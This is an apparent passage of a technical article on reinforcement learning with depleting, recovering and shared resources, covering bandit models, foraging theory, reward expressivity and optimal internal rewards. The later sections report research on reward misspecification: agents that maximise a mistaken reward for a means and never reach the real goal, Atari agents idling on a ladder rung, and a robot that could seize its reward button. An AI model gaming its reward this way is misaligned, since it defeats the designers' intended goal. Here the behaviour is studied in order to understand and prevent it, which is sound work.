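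The harder problem is noticing that an arm's payoff has declined. In one simulation by Levine and colleagues, one arm always paid 0.5 on average, while the other paid 1 for its first 7,500 pulls and 0.4 afterwards. An agent that judged the second arm by the average of all its past rewards would need another 37,500 pulls to bring that average down to 0.5, but the simulation lasted only 30,000 steps. Levine and colleagues' algorithm averages only the most recent pulls of each arm. It won 100 times against each of three standard algorithms, and they proved that its regret grows roughly as T^(2/3). Regret in the classical problem can grow as slowly as √T, and *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (2018) shows that it can grow just as slowly when payoffs fall by a bounded amount per pull.

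A greedy agent can fail if one arm declines with use and another with time. Suppose an agent has 20 steps, and arm A gives a reward of 1 for each of its first ten pulls and nothing after that. Arm B gives 0.6 per pull through step ten and nothing later, whether or not the agent uses it. The greedy agent exhausts arm A first and collects 10, but by then arm B gives nothing. If it had started with arm B, it would have collected 6 and then 10 more from arm A. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (2026) proves that a greedy agent can fail this way even when it knows all the current rewards. Learning doesn't solve the problem either, because the agent should use arm B first only if arm A will decline before the last step, and it can't find that out without pulling arm A.

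### Payoffs that recover with rest

The simplest form of recovery is a waiting period. *Last Switch Dependent Bandits with Monotone Payoff Functions* (2023) defines a blocking bandit as one in which each arm has a fixed average payoff but becomes unavailable for a known number of steps after each pull.

Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 and can be pulled at most once every three steps, while arm B gives 0.9 and can be pulled at most once every two. A greedy agent pulls A, then B, then has to wait a step because both are unavailable, so it averages 1.9/3, or about 0.63 per step. If it instead repeats the sequence B, A, B, wait, it averages 2.8/4 = 0.7 per step. This sequence uses the better arm less often but fits in more pulls overall. Basu and colleagues, who introduced blocking bandits in 2019, proved that the greedy policy collects at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total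 in the long run.

In other models, an arm is always available but pays more after a longer rest. Immorlica's *Recharging Bandits* describes a model from a 2018 paper with Robert Kleinberg in which the payoff is an increasing, concave function of the time since the last pull, so each further step of rest adds no more than the one before. Kleinberg and Immorlica proved that repeating schedules can get arbitrarily close to the best average reward. They also gave a method for computing near-optimal schedules and showed how an agent that has to learn the payoffs can keep its regret growing more slowly than T.

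Laforgue, Clerici and colleagues (2021) also report in *A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits* that, with concave payoffs, the greedy policy earns at least half the optimum. The two-source example fits this model, and the greedy policy earns 1.0 there, or 71% of the optimal 1.4.

Without concavity there is no such floor. Laforgue and colleagues give an example with two arms. The first never gives any reward. The second gives 1 after a rest, but only a small amount ε if the agent also pulled it at the previous step. The greedy agent pulls the second arm every time because ε is greater than zero. With ε = 0.01, it collects about 11 units of reward in 1,000 steps. Alternating between the arms would collect 500, because each pull of the first arm gives the second time to recover.

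Finding the best schedule is much harder than with declining payoffs. Papadigenopoulos, Caramanis and Shakkottai (2022), in *Non-Stationary Bandits under Recharging Payoffs*, note that the problem is NP-hard even when the agent knows every payoff, so no known method stays fast as the number of arms grows. They studied payoffs that never fall as an arm rests but need not be concave. For such payoffs, the best earlier algorithm guaranteed a quarter of the optimum. Theirs guarantees about 63% in the long run if the agent pulls one arm per step, and about 73% if it can pull two.

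An agent can also repeat a fixed cycle. Laforgue and colleagues proved that if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the best cycle of d steps over K arms earns at most K/d less per step than the best schedule of any kind. This is because the agent could repeat the most rewarding stretch of d steps from the best schedule. The arms may start each repetition less rested than they were in the original stretch, but this affects only the first pull of each arm, so each repetition loses at most 1 per arm. With 10 arms and a cycle of 1,000 steps, the loss is at most 0.01 per step.

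Their own model also lets an arm's reward shrink with every consecutive pull, in which case the bound becomes (K + 2)/d. Their learning algorithm has regret of order T^(3/4), but it has to solve an NP-hard planning problem. *Dynamic Planning and Learning under Recovering Rewards* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2021) also uses periodic schedules. In its model, the agent can pull several of its N arms at once, and an arm's reward drops immediately after it is pulled and then recovers. Regret grows roughly as N√T, measured against a benchmark computed with full knowledge of the rewards.

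### Tiring of the same thing

Time since the last pull is a crude measure of how depleted an arm is. Someone who has heard a song ten times today is probably more tired of it than someone who has heard it once, even if both last heard it an hour ago. Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, therefore give each arm a satiation level s, which rises with use and fades with rest:

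s' = ρ(s + 1) if the agent pulls the arm, and s' = ρs if it doesn't

Here s' is the level at the next step, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the share of satiation that carries over. A pull gives a reward of b − cs, where b is the reward from a fresh arm and c measures how strongly satiation reduces it. With b = 10, c = 2 and ρ = 0.8, consecutive pulls give 10, 8.4, 7.1 and so on, falling towards 2.

If all arms have the same b, c and ρ and there is no randomness, the greedy policy is optimal and rotates through them. If the arms differ, it can be suboptimal. In one instance of an example by Leqi and colleagues, the agent has four steps, with ρ = 0.5 and c = 1 for both arms. When fresh, arm one yields a reward of 1 and arm two yields 1.875. A greedy agent pulls arm two at every step and receives 1.875, 1.375, 1.125 and 1, a total of 5.375. If it switches to arm one for the third step, it receives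 0.125 less at that step, but arm two recovers enough to yield 1.5 instead of 1 at the fourth. The total rises to 5.75.

Computing the best sequence over a long period is slow, so Leqi and colleagues also tested agents that plan in shorter blocks. With five arms and 30 steps, the full calculation took 1,610 seconds. Planning in blocks of up to 15 steps took less than 2 seconds and earned a similar total reward.

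Leqi and colleagues proved that when an agent has to learn the satiation rates, its regret grows roughly as T^(2/3). This regret compares the agent with the best plan for each block of steps, starting from the satiation levels its own earlier choices produced. An agent that has already worn out its best arms is therefore compared only with what it could still earn from them. They acknowledge that low regret over single-step blocks doesn't imply a high total reward, because the agent might have earned more by letting some arms recover.

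### One budget for all the arms

In the problems above, using one arm doesn't deplete the others. Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins introduced bandits with knapsacks in 2013 to model arms that share a limited budget. Each pull yields a reward and uses some of the budget, and the run ends when the budget is gone or time is up.

Suppose the agent has 100 steps and a budget of 150 units. Arm A gives a reward of 3 and uses 2 units, while arm B gives 2 and uses 1. If the agent pulls only A, the budget runs out after 75 steps and it collects 225. If it pulls only B, it collects 200 and has 50 units left over. If it pulls each arm 50 times, it uses the whole budget and collects 250. The best policy therefore mixes the two arms, even though their rewards never change. For agents that have to learn the rewards and resource use, Badanidiyuru and colleagues proved that regret grows more slowly than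 the number of steps, provided the budget grows in proportion to that number.

If the budget refills by 1.5 units at the start of each step, the agent can alternate between B and A indefinitely and average a reward of 2.5 per step. The reward doesn't refill the budget here, unlike in a survival bandit, where the agent has to maintain its budget from the rewards it earns.

### When to leave a patch

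Many sources run down gradually while an agent is using them. A bird in a berry bush picks the easy berries first, and eventually does better by flying to another bush. According to Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem, published in 1976, the best time to leave is when the rate of gain in the current patch falls to the average rate for the whole environment, including travel time.

To derive it, let g(T) be the total food gained in T steps in a patch, and let t be the travel time to the next one. If all patches are alike, the long-run rate of gain is

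E = g(T)/(t + T)

and it changes with the length of the stay according to

dE/dT = (g'(T) − E)/(t + T)

where g'(T) is the current rate of gain in the patch. If g'(T) is above E, staying longer raises the average. If it is below E, staying longer lowers the average. The best stay therefore satisfies g'(T) = E.

With several types of patch, let Pᵢ be the share of type i. The average becomes

E = ΣPᵢgᵢ(Tᵢ)/(t + ΣPᵢTᵢ)

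and setting its derivative to zero for each type gives gᵢ'(Tᵢ) = E. The forager should leave every patch at the same rate of gain, which it usually reaches later in a rich patch than in a poor one. Longer travel lowers E, so it should also stay longer when patches are far apart.

A similar comparison shows when the agent should return in the two-source example. Until source one is full, lengthening the cycle by one step adds 1 unit from source one and 0.5 from source two. This total of 1.5 is above the average for every cycle in the table, so the agent should keep waiting. After source one is full, another step adds only 0.5 and lowers the average.

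The theorem assumes that the forager knows the average rate and always arrives at a fresh patch. If patches refill slowly, a forager that leaves at the right moment may return to a patch that is still half empty. Its best leaving time then depends on when it plans to come back, as in the bandit problems with recovery.

### Learning when a reward is shrinking

Standard learning methods estimate the value of a state as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. *A State Representation for Diminishing Rewards* (Moskovitz, Hromadka and colleagues, 2023) showed that this doesn't work if the reward in a state shrinks with each visit and the agent doesn't track past visits as part of the state. In the paper's model, the reward in a state is r at the first visit, λr at the second and λ²r at the third, where λ is between 0 and 1.

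Collecting a reward reduces what the agent would get by coming back for it. To account for this, the agent needs to know how much of the next state's value depends on returning to the current one, and a single number for that value isn't enough to work this out. The agent could instead include the number of past visits in the state, as with the level of the pool, but the number of possible states grows quickly. With ten possible visit counts at each of three patches, there are a thousand combinations for every position of the agent.

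Moskovitz and colleagues' solution is to learn a separate quantity for each pair of states. Φ(s, g) is the expected number of future visits to state g, starting from state s. Later visits count for less because of discounting, and each repeat visit counts for λ times as much as the one before. For a fixed policy, these quantities satisfy

Φ(s, s) = 1 + γλ × the expected value of Φ(s', s)

Φ(s, g) = γ × the expected value of Φ(s', g), if g is not s

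where s' is the next state. Multiplying Φ(s, g) by the first-visit reward in g and adding up over all g gives the value of the policy. For example, an agent that stays for ever in a state paying 10 would expect a return of 100 at γ = 0.9 if the reward never shrank. With λ = 0.5, Φ(s, s) is 1/(1 − 0.45), so the state is worth only about 18.

In one experiment, the agent moved through four rooms containing three rewards, each of which halved with every visit. It chose among four ready-made policies using estimates that assumed λ was 0, 0.5 or 1. The correct value, 0.5, gave the highest returns over 50 episodes. Agents stayed too long at a reward when they overestimated λ and left too early when they underestimated it. Moskovitz and colleagues then built an agent that learns λ from the rewards it receives. In environments with different distances between rewards, it left, on average, close to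 the times predicted by the marginal value theorem, with the predictions adjusted for discounting if the agent discounted future rewards.

Φ describes only future visits, so the agent also needs to know how far each reward has already shrunk. Rewards return to full size only when an episode ends. Moskovitz and colleagues proposed three rules for gradual refilling and tried one in a small experiment, but left a fuller study for later.

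### Do foragers need a model of the world?

*World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents leave patches at better times if they learn to predict their environment. The agents moved through a two-dimensional world with two patches 3, 5, 7 or 9 steps apart. An agent received 30e^(−0.01n) for its nth step in a patch, so the reward fell by about 1% per step. The patch darkened as the reward fell. Each episode lasted 1,500 steps.

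Only DreamerV2, of the three algorithms, learns a world model, a network that predicts future observations and rewards. It trains its policy on sequences of events that this network generates. PPO and R2D2 learn directly from experience. Fonseca and colleagues trained each algorithm for 1.5 million steps, in three runs. R2D2 showed no sign of learning, so they tested only the other two, running the best policy from each 25 times at each distance.

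Their formula gives a best stay of about 24 steps when the patches are 3 steps apart, and about 30, 35 and 40 steps at the longer distances. DreamerV2's stays were close to these values, though it tended to stay slightly too long, as many animals do. PPO stayed much too long at every distance, and its average stay was longest at the shortest distance, where it should have left soonest. It also wandered between patches, following longer routes.

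Small errors in leaving time have little effect on reward here. At a distance of 3, an agent that stays 30 steps instead of 24 loses less than 1% of its average reward, and one that stays 60 steps loses only about 9%. An agent can therefore collect almost the maximum reward even if its leaving time clearly differs from the theorem's, and reward gives a learning algorithm only a weak signal about exactly when to leave.

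Fonseca and colleagues conclude that agents leave patches efficiently because they can anticipate, not through reward maximisation alone, but their experiment is too narrow to establish this. It compares one algorithm that has a world model with two that don't, and the algorithms also differ in other ways, such as how they update their policies. They didn't tune any of the algorithms for the task, so PPO might have done better with other settings or more training. Moskovitz and colleagues cite earlier agents that learned as if rewards never shrank and still left patches at roughly the right time. Moskovitz and colleagues' own agent also came close to the theorem's predictions, using expected visits rather than imagined sequences of events. A world model may make good leaving times easier to learn, but these results suggest that an agent can learn them without one.

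Fonseca and colleagues' formula also assumes that every trip ends at a full patch. Their agents therefore had to learn when to leave a patch, but not how long to let it recover before going back.

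## The agent's goal and the reward the environment pays

An agent that leaves every patch at the best moment collects the most food, but its designer may have wanted something else, such as patches that stay productive. "The reward" can mean the number the environment gives at each step, the outcome the designer wants, or whatever the trained policy pursues. The explanation for why an agent empties its pool depends on which meaning is used.

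The agent with γ = 0.7 maximised its return by emptying the 100-unit pool when A = 1.25, because γA is below 1. The environment correctly gave it one unit of reward for each unit taken. If the designer wanted 100 units quickly, nothing went wrong. If the designer wanted a lasting supply, the mistake was in the specification, meaning the reward together with the discount factor, since the same reward would have preserved the pool at γ = 0.9. The agent that starved on the pasture, however, did badly even by its own reward, so in that case the learning failed.

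None of this shows what the policy's goal is. A policy might empty the pool because it compares discounted returns and finds that emptying is best, or because it has learned to take whatever is there. These two policies behave identically in this pool, but they would differ in a pool with A = 1.5, where taking 33 units a step for ever is worth 111 at γ = 0.7. Given the new growth factor, the first policy would limit what it takes, while the second would still empty the pool.

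### Survival as a reward

Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that a designer can express every goal as a reward, and Michael Littman took up the idea in 2017. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) cites their reward hypothesis, which is that having any goal or purpose amounts to trying to make total reward as high as possible on average. The reward at each step is a single number.

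The goal of lasting as long as possible seems opposed to maximising, but it fits the hypothesis easily. Suppose the agent needs 5 units at every step, can't store anything and dies if it falls short. The environment pays it 1 for each step it survives, however much it takes. Without discounting, its return is the number of steps it survives, T. With discounting, the return is

1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1) = (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

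which also rises with T. In the full pool with A = 1.25, an agent that takes everything at once survives one step and gets a return of 1. If it takes between 5 and 20 units a step, it survives for ever, which is worth 3.3 even at γ = 0.7. The agent that emptied the pool under the old reward now preserves it. The depletion threshold at γA = 1 no longer applies, because extra units have no value to this agent.

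Discounting still matters when survival is uncertain. Suppose the agent can either survive exactly ten steps or toss a coin between dying after one step and never dying. At γ = 0.9, the ten certain steps are worth 6.5 and the coin toss is worth 5.5, so the agent chooses the ten steps. At γ = 0.99, the values are 9.6 and 50.5, so it chooses the coin toss. Under the average-reward criterion, any life that ends has a value of zero, so the agent maximises its chance of never dying. The designer has to choose which of these objectives "as long as possible" should mean.

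The designer also has to decide whether to reward the survival of the agent or of the pool. If the environment gave a reward of 1 for each step at which the pool wasn't empty, an agent that didn't need the resource to survive would do best by never taking any. Most designers want the agent to take some of the resource without emptying the pool, and those two aims together are harder to express as one number.

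### What a goal must satisfy

Bowling and colleagues set out to determine exactly when the reward hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. They then ask when a Markov reward, one that depends only on the latest step, can reproduce that preference. They prove that it can if and only if the preference meets five conditions. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

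- Completeness: the designer can compare any two prospects, even if only to call them equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

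Bowling and colleagues call the fifth condition temporal γ-indifference. Putting the same step in front of two possible futures has to multiply the difference in value between them by a factor that depends only on that step. The value of a history then has a familiar form:

value = r(t) + γ(t) × value of the rest

Here r(t) is the reward for step t and γ(t) is a discount factor that may vary from step to step.

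Survival passes the test, because the reward can be 1 for each step survived, with γ(t) equal to 1 until the fatal step, where it drops to 0. Maximising the chance that the pool never falls below 20 units also passes. The agent receives a reward of −1 the first time the pool falls below 20, and γ(t) is 0 at that step, so later rewards don't count.

Some other sustaining goals cannot be expressed by a reward for the latest step alone. One example is making the lowest level the pool ever reaches as high as possible on average. Suppose two futures have lowest levels of 60 and 40. Adding a step at level 80 before each leaves both minima unchanged, so the difference stays at 20, a factor of 1. If the minima are instead 90 and 60, the same step lowers the 90 to 80, and the difference falls from 30 to 20, a factor of two thirds. A reward for the latest step alone would require the same factor in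 both comparisons.

Adding memory to the state solves the problem in this case. Bowling and colleagues point out that the first four conditions are enough if the reward may depend on the whole history, because the reward at each step can then equal the change in the history's value. Here the state would only need to record the lowest level so far, and the environment would give the agent a negative reward for each new low.

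Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. In their setup, a designer has a task in mind and looks for a reward that will get a learning agent to do it. One of their examples is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, which can be any of the four. If the state is only the agent's position, no reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

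A smaller example of theirs has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. In a fishing version, a boat alternates between two bays and can fish or pass in each. The manager wants it to fish one bay and leave the other alone, but doesn't mind which. If both acceptable policies are optimal, then fishing and passing are equally good in each bay, so fishing in both is also optimal, which is what the manager wanted to prevent. Again the state is missing some history. If it recorded which bay the boat had already fished, the manager could penalise fishing the other one.

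Such tasks are not rare. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* also reports tests on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. The tests used a method that either finds a suitable reward or proves that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

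### Limits, priorities and the ability to recover

More memory doesn't help when a goal violates independence. Suppose the designer wants the largest take that keeps the risk of emptying the pool at or below 1%. Plan A carries no risk and yields 10 units, while plan B carries a 0.8% risk and yields 12, so the designer prefers B. Now suppose a coin toss decides between the chosen plan and a third plan with a 1.5% risk. The overall risk is 0.75% with A and 1.15% with B, so only A stays within the limit. The designer now prefers A, although the third plan is the same in both cases.

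Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a similar result for an agent with several rewards. A single Markov reward can rank all policies as the designer does only if the designer's ranking follows a weighted sum of the separate rewards. A weighted sum has a fixed rate of exchange, so if a unit of expected catch is worth two units of the pool's score, it is worth two even when the pool is in danger. No fixed rate fits a designer who wants to maximise the catch once the pool's score reaches a minimum, because below the minimum no amount of catch makes up for a lower score, and above it the score no longer matters.

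They also show that a designer can't make an agent cautious about its total by rewarding it with, for example, the logarithm of its return. When γ is at least 0.5, the only rewards that preserve the order of all possible returns are those that only rescale or shift them. The logarithm of what the agent collects at each step is still an ordinary reward because, unlike caution about the total, it doesn't depend on how much the agent has already collected.

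These results concern the ranking of all policies, a demanding standard. If only the best policy matters, a designer can make any single deterministic policy optimal by rewarding the agent for following it, as long as the policy depends only on the current state. In the 100-unit pool, the designer could give a reward of 1 whenever the agent took exactly the amount above 80. This requires the designer to have solved the problem already. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter standard because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly.

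Absolute priorities violate continuity. Suppose a designer prefers a catch of 20 to a catch of 10 but wouldn't accept any risk to the species, however small, to get the extra 10. Then no gamble between the catch of 20 and extinction is as good as the catch of 10. A very large penalty for extinction can approximate this preference, but it still makes some small enough risk acceptable. Completeness fails if the designer can't compare two outcomes. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) raises this problem for values such as happiness and justice, and a fishery manager might likewise be unable to compare this year's catch with the existence of a species.

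Perhaps the most natural sustaining goal is to keep the pool at a level from which it can recover. This goal depends on what could still happen, whereas an ordinary reward depends on what does happen. Skalse and Abate call such goals modal and give the example of an agent that should always be able to return to its starting state, whether or not it ever does. In the pool that dies out below 20 units, the designer can penalise the agent for leaving fewer than 20. In a pool that dies out below 30, the same reward would let the agent leave 25 without penalty, and the pool would die out. Skalse and Abate prove that each environment has an ordinary reward that ranks policies as the modal goal does, but that no single reward does so in every environment unless the goal doesn't really depend on how the environment behaves.

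| Goal | Can a reward express it? |
|---|---|
| Survive as many steps as possible on average | Yes: 1 per step survived, without discounting |
| Maximise the chance that the pool never falls below 20 | Yes: a charge at the first fall, after which nothing counts |
| Keep the lowest level ever reached as high as possible | Only if the state records the lowest level so far |
| Take as much as possible with at most a 1% risk of emptying the pool | No: it needs a separate limit on risk |
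| Never risk the pool for any gain | No, though a large penalty can come close |
| Stay where the pool can recover, whatever its growth rule | Only separately for each growth rule |

An agent that sustains a pool or itself often still maximises, but it maximises a different quantity. In the first two rows of the table, the designer changes the reward and can keep the usual theory and learning algorithms. In the third row, the designer also has to change the state. A different kind of formal objective is needed only to limit risk, give the pool absolute priority or make one instruction work in pools with unknown dynamics. Reinforcement learning can still help in some of these cases, and Skalse and Abate list specialised algorithms for constraints, risk and some modal goals.

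### Training on a reward that differs from the goal

A reward that expresses the designer's goal perfectly may still be a poor one to train on. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, distinguish the objective reward, which measures what the designer wants, from the internal reward, which the agent tries to maximise. Singh and Lewis had examined where rewards come from with Andrew Barto in 2009. The optimal reward problem is to choose the internal reward that produces the best agent by the designer's standard:

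best internal reward = the R for which an agent that maximises R collects the most objective reward

The objective reward is itself one of the candidates, so the best choice can't do worse than it.

Sorg and colleagues tested this on a simulated bird that hunts for worms in three dead-end corridors. There is always one worm, at the end of a corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird's internal reward combined a term for eating with a term for trying actions it hadn't recently tried in its current state. The researchers searched for the best weights by simulating many birds.

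In one experiment, the bird could see the worm only when standing on it. The bird planned far ahead, but its model treated this partial view as the complete state.

| Agent | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Acts at random | 6.0 |
| Trained on worms eaten | 0.0086 |
| Trained on the best internal reward | 74.5 |
| Tracks where the worm could be and plans accordingly | 115.3 |

The bird that received only the designer's reward ate less than one worm in 100,000 steps, far fewer than a bird acting at random. The best internal reward gave nearly seven times as much weight to novelty as to eating, and the bird that received it performed 65% as well as the one with a proper model. The designer didn't care about novelty, but rewarding it made the bird search systematically, which made up for what it couldn't remember.

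In another experiment, the bird could see everything but planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The internal reward made no difference to birds that didn't plan at all or that could plan eight or more steps ahead, which was far enough to reach a worm from anywhere. It helped birds between these extremes a great deal, in some cases at least as much as planning two steps further. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that agents without such limits would never gain from a separate internal reward.

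The same idea works in the 100-unit pool with A = 1.25. Suppose the designer discounts future units at γ = 0.9, but the agent considers only the current step. If its reward is 1 per unit taken, it takes all 100. If it also gets a reward of 1.1 for each unit it leaves, up to 80 units, taking 20 from a full pool gives 20 + 88 = 108, more than the 100 from taking everything. When the pool holds 40, leaving them all gives 44 and taking them all gives 40, so the agent waits. It follows the constant-escapement policy without planning, and the designer's return from a full pool rises from 100 to 200.

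The cap on the reward for leaving units is essential because, without it, leaving all 100 would earn the agent 110, more than the 108, and it would never take anything. The pool would always be full, but the designer's return would be zero.

### When a means becomes an end

This designer values a full pool only as a means to future harvests. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (AAAI 2026) that even a small reward for a means can ruin an agent's performance.

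Their example has three states. The common state pays 0, the instrumental state pays −1 and the terminal state pays a large amount M. The agent can stay or move. From the common state, a move succeeds with only a small probability ε. From the instrumental state, a move always leads to the terminal state, and from there the agent returns to the common state. The designer wants the highest average reward, so the agent should always move. It then averages

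ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε)

With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is about 0.97 per step. The agent spends 98% of its time trying to leave the common state.

Suppose the training reward is correct except in the instrumental state, where it is M/20 = 5. An agent that stays there collects 5 per step. An agent that keeps moving visits the instrumental and terminal states once each in about 102 steps, so it averages about 1.03. The agent that maximises the training reward therefore stays in the instrumental state forever, where it gets −1 per step by the designer's measure, the worst possible average.

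In general, staying pays more than moving when the reward b for the instrumental state satisfies

b > εM/(1 + ε)

With these numbers, the limit is 0.99, less than 1% of the reward for the terminal state. The limit falls as the real reward becomes rarer, and a mistaken reward of M/20 is enough to outweigh the real one whenever ε is below 1/19.

Marklund and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to two conditions. The first is that some states give a high reward but can't be visited often. The second is that other states, which are valuable because of where they lead, can be visited often but give rewards well below average. A slowly ripening crop meets both conditions. Suppose a harvest gives a reward of 100 and the crop takes 100 steps to ripen again, so harvesting regularly gives an average of 1 per step. If the designer adds a reward of 2 for every step at which the crop is ripe, an agent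 that harvests every time gets an average of 1.02 per step, while one that leaves the crop ripe gets 2, so an agent that maximises reward will never harvest.

The 100-unit pool with A = 1.25 doesn't meet the first condition, since 20 units can be harvested from it at every step. An agent that plans far ahead with γ = 0.9 would stop harvesting only if the reward for each unit left in the pool were above 1, the value of a harvested unit. A smaller reward would do no harm there, so the danger of rewarding a means depends a great deal on how fast the pool refills.

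This kind of error can come from people's feedback as well as from careless design. A common way to learn a reward from people is to show them pairs of short clips and ask which they prefer. The usual method assumes that they judge only what happens within each clip, but people may also judge where it is leading. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people do this, each clip shows a single step, and there is unlimited data with comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value of each state, including everything expected to follow. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, an agent trained on that reward gets −1 per step whenever M is above about 1.01.

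Marklund and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with rewards learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to climb a ladder to get a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In *Private Eye*, it moved back and forth under a window where a suspect was hiding. These cases resemble the theory, but the proof that a slight error is enough to cause such failures covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that learned rewards in real settings are unlikely to be the exact mixture of reward and value that the proof assumes.

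Rewarding a means can nonetheless speed up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that a designer can do this without changing which policies are better, by assigning a potential to each state and rewarding the agent for changes in it. The agent then gains reward when the crop ripens and loses the same amount, apart from discounting, when it harvests, but it gets nothing for standing by.

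Rewarding a means helped the bird, though it ruins the agent in the three-state example, because Sorg and colleagues judged each internal reward by how many worms birds with a particular limitation ate. A reward that trapped those birds would have scored badly. That check applies only to the agent and environment in the test. If the designer later gives the same reward to an agent that plans further ahead, that agent may find a way to collect it that the weaker one missed.

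### What the trained agent pursues

So far, the agents have pursued the reward they received. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks, generally doesn't produce agents that do this. He predicts that such agents won't come to value reward mainly for its own sake. Separately, he argues that reward is a signal that changes the network, making it more likely to repeat whatever computations led to the reward, and that it doesn't tell the agent how good an outcome is.

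His main example is a robot that gets a reward when it puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment its network is presumably processing rubbish and bins, so training strengthens the computations that deal with those. Suppose the robot later learns that a button controls the reward. It has no obvious reason to press the button, because training hasn't strengthened any tendency to seek the reward signal itself. Pressing it might even change the robot so that it stopped collecting rubbish, so a robot that wanted the rubbish gone would have a reason not to press it.

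Training selects agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the robot gets a reward exactly when the rubbish reaches the bin, training can't distinguish a robot whose goal is reward from one whose goal is to get the rubbish into the bin. He adds that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but most people don't try to make as many copies of them as possible.

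Mathematical guarantees like the one for Q-learning don't settle the question either, because they assume the agent tries every action, and Turner points out that an agent that did so in the real world would soon destroy itself.

*Reward is not the optimization target* contains arguments but no experiments, and in 2023 Turner added a note limiting its claims to model-free policy-gradient methods. These methods adjust a policy directly from the rewards it receives, without learning to predict the environment. An agent that predicts the reward from each plan and chooses the plan with the highest predicted reward does have reward as its target. The first commenter on the post accepts that learned policies probably don't purely optimise anything. But the commenter notes that deep reinforcement learning typically searches for policies that get a lot of reward, and doubts that policies would depart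 from reward-seeking in the particular ways Turner describes.

Turner's note also has a counterexample among the cases it covers. Suppose a policy-gradient method trains a simple network to choose between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. If the experimenter then stops the training and swaps the levers, the network keeps choosing left, as Turner would expect. Now suppose the network has a memory, receives its past rewards as input, and trains on many rounds in which the levers swap. After training ends, it can respond to a swap by trying the left lever a few times, getting nothing and switching to the right. The training method never modelled the environment, but it produced a policy that tracks reward. Whether a policy does this depends on the network and on how varied the training was, not just on the algorithm.

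This is less of a problem for Turner's second claim than for his first. A reward can shape an agent whether or not the agent comes to pursue it, and the optimal reward problem already treats reward this way, since rewards are evaluated there by the agents they produce. So a reward of 1 for each step survived doesn't guarantee an agent that tries to survive. The agent might instead learn habits that kept it alive in the training pool.

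Such habits can be better or worse for the pool than maximising. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 trains in the pool with A = 1.25, with a reward for each unit taken, and learns to take whatever exceeds 80. If the growth factor later drops to 1.1, an agent that maximised its return would take all 100 units from the full pool, because continuing to leave 80 would return only 92. An agent that had learned the habit would keep leaving 80, taking 8 units a step, and so preserve the pool. But the agent that learned to take everything at γ = 0.7 would also empty a faster-growing pool, where holding back would have earned it more reward.

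## How much to store when renewal is random

An agent can leave the resource it doesn't need yet in the pool, where it may grow, or move it into a private store, where it is safe from anything that happens to the pool but stays the same or slowly decays. In the 100-unit pool with A = 1.25, each of the first 80 units left in the pool grows by a quarter, while a stored unit remains one unit. Those 80 units grow to fill the pool, so any units beyond them would be wasted and are better stored. With steady growth, an agent that wants a reserve should therefore fill the pool first and store only what would otherwise be wasted.

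Random renewal gives the agent another reason to store. In the environment with a prosperous and a degraded state, a degraded spell lasted five steps on average, because the chance of recovery was 20% per step. Suppose an agent needs one unit per step and receives nothing during such a spell. A store of 5 units covers a spell of average length, but 33% of spells (0.8⁵) last longer. To get through 99% of spells, the agent needs 21 units.

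Storing a unit depletes the pool as much as eating it does, which becomes a safety concern when others depend on the same pool. The model below avoids this complication by assuming that the agent's actions don't affect how fast the resource arrives.

### A store that fills by chance

At each step, the agent receives 2 units with probability p and otherwise nothing. It needs 1 unit per step. After a good step, it puts the spare unit in a store that holds at most B units, or loses it if the store is full. After a bad step, it draws one unit from the store. The agent is ruined the first time a bad step occurs when the store is empty.

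To find how long an agent with a full store can expect to last, write q = 1 − p for the chance of a bad step, and D(s) for the expected number of steps until the store first falls from s to s − 1. D(0) is the expected time to ruin from an empty store. When the store is full, good steps change nothing and the agent only waits for the first bad one, so

D(B) = 1/q

Below that level, a good step raises the store to s + 1, and it then has to fall by two units instead of one:

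D(s) = 1 + p[D(s + 1) + D(s)], which gives D(s) = [1 + pD(s + 1)]/q

The expected life is the sum D(B) + D(B − 1) + … + D(0), and it includes the step at which ruin occurs. At p = 0.5 the terms are 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 2(B + 1), and their sum is (B + 1)(B + 2). For any other p, with ρ = p/q, it is

expected life = [ρ(ρ^(B+1) − 1)/(ρ − 1) − (B + 1)]/(p − q)

| Store size B | p = 0.4 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.6 |
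|---|---|---|---|
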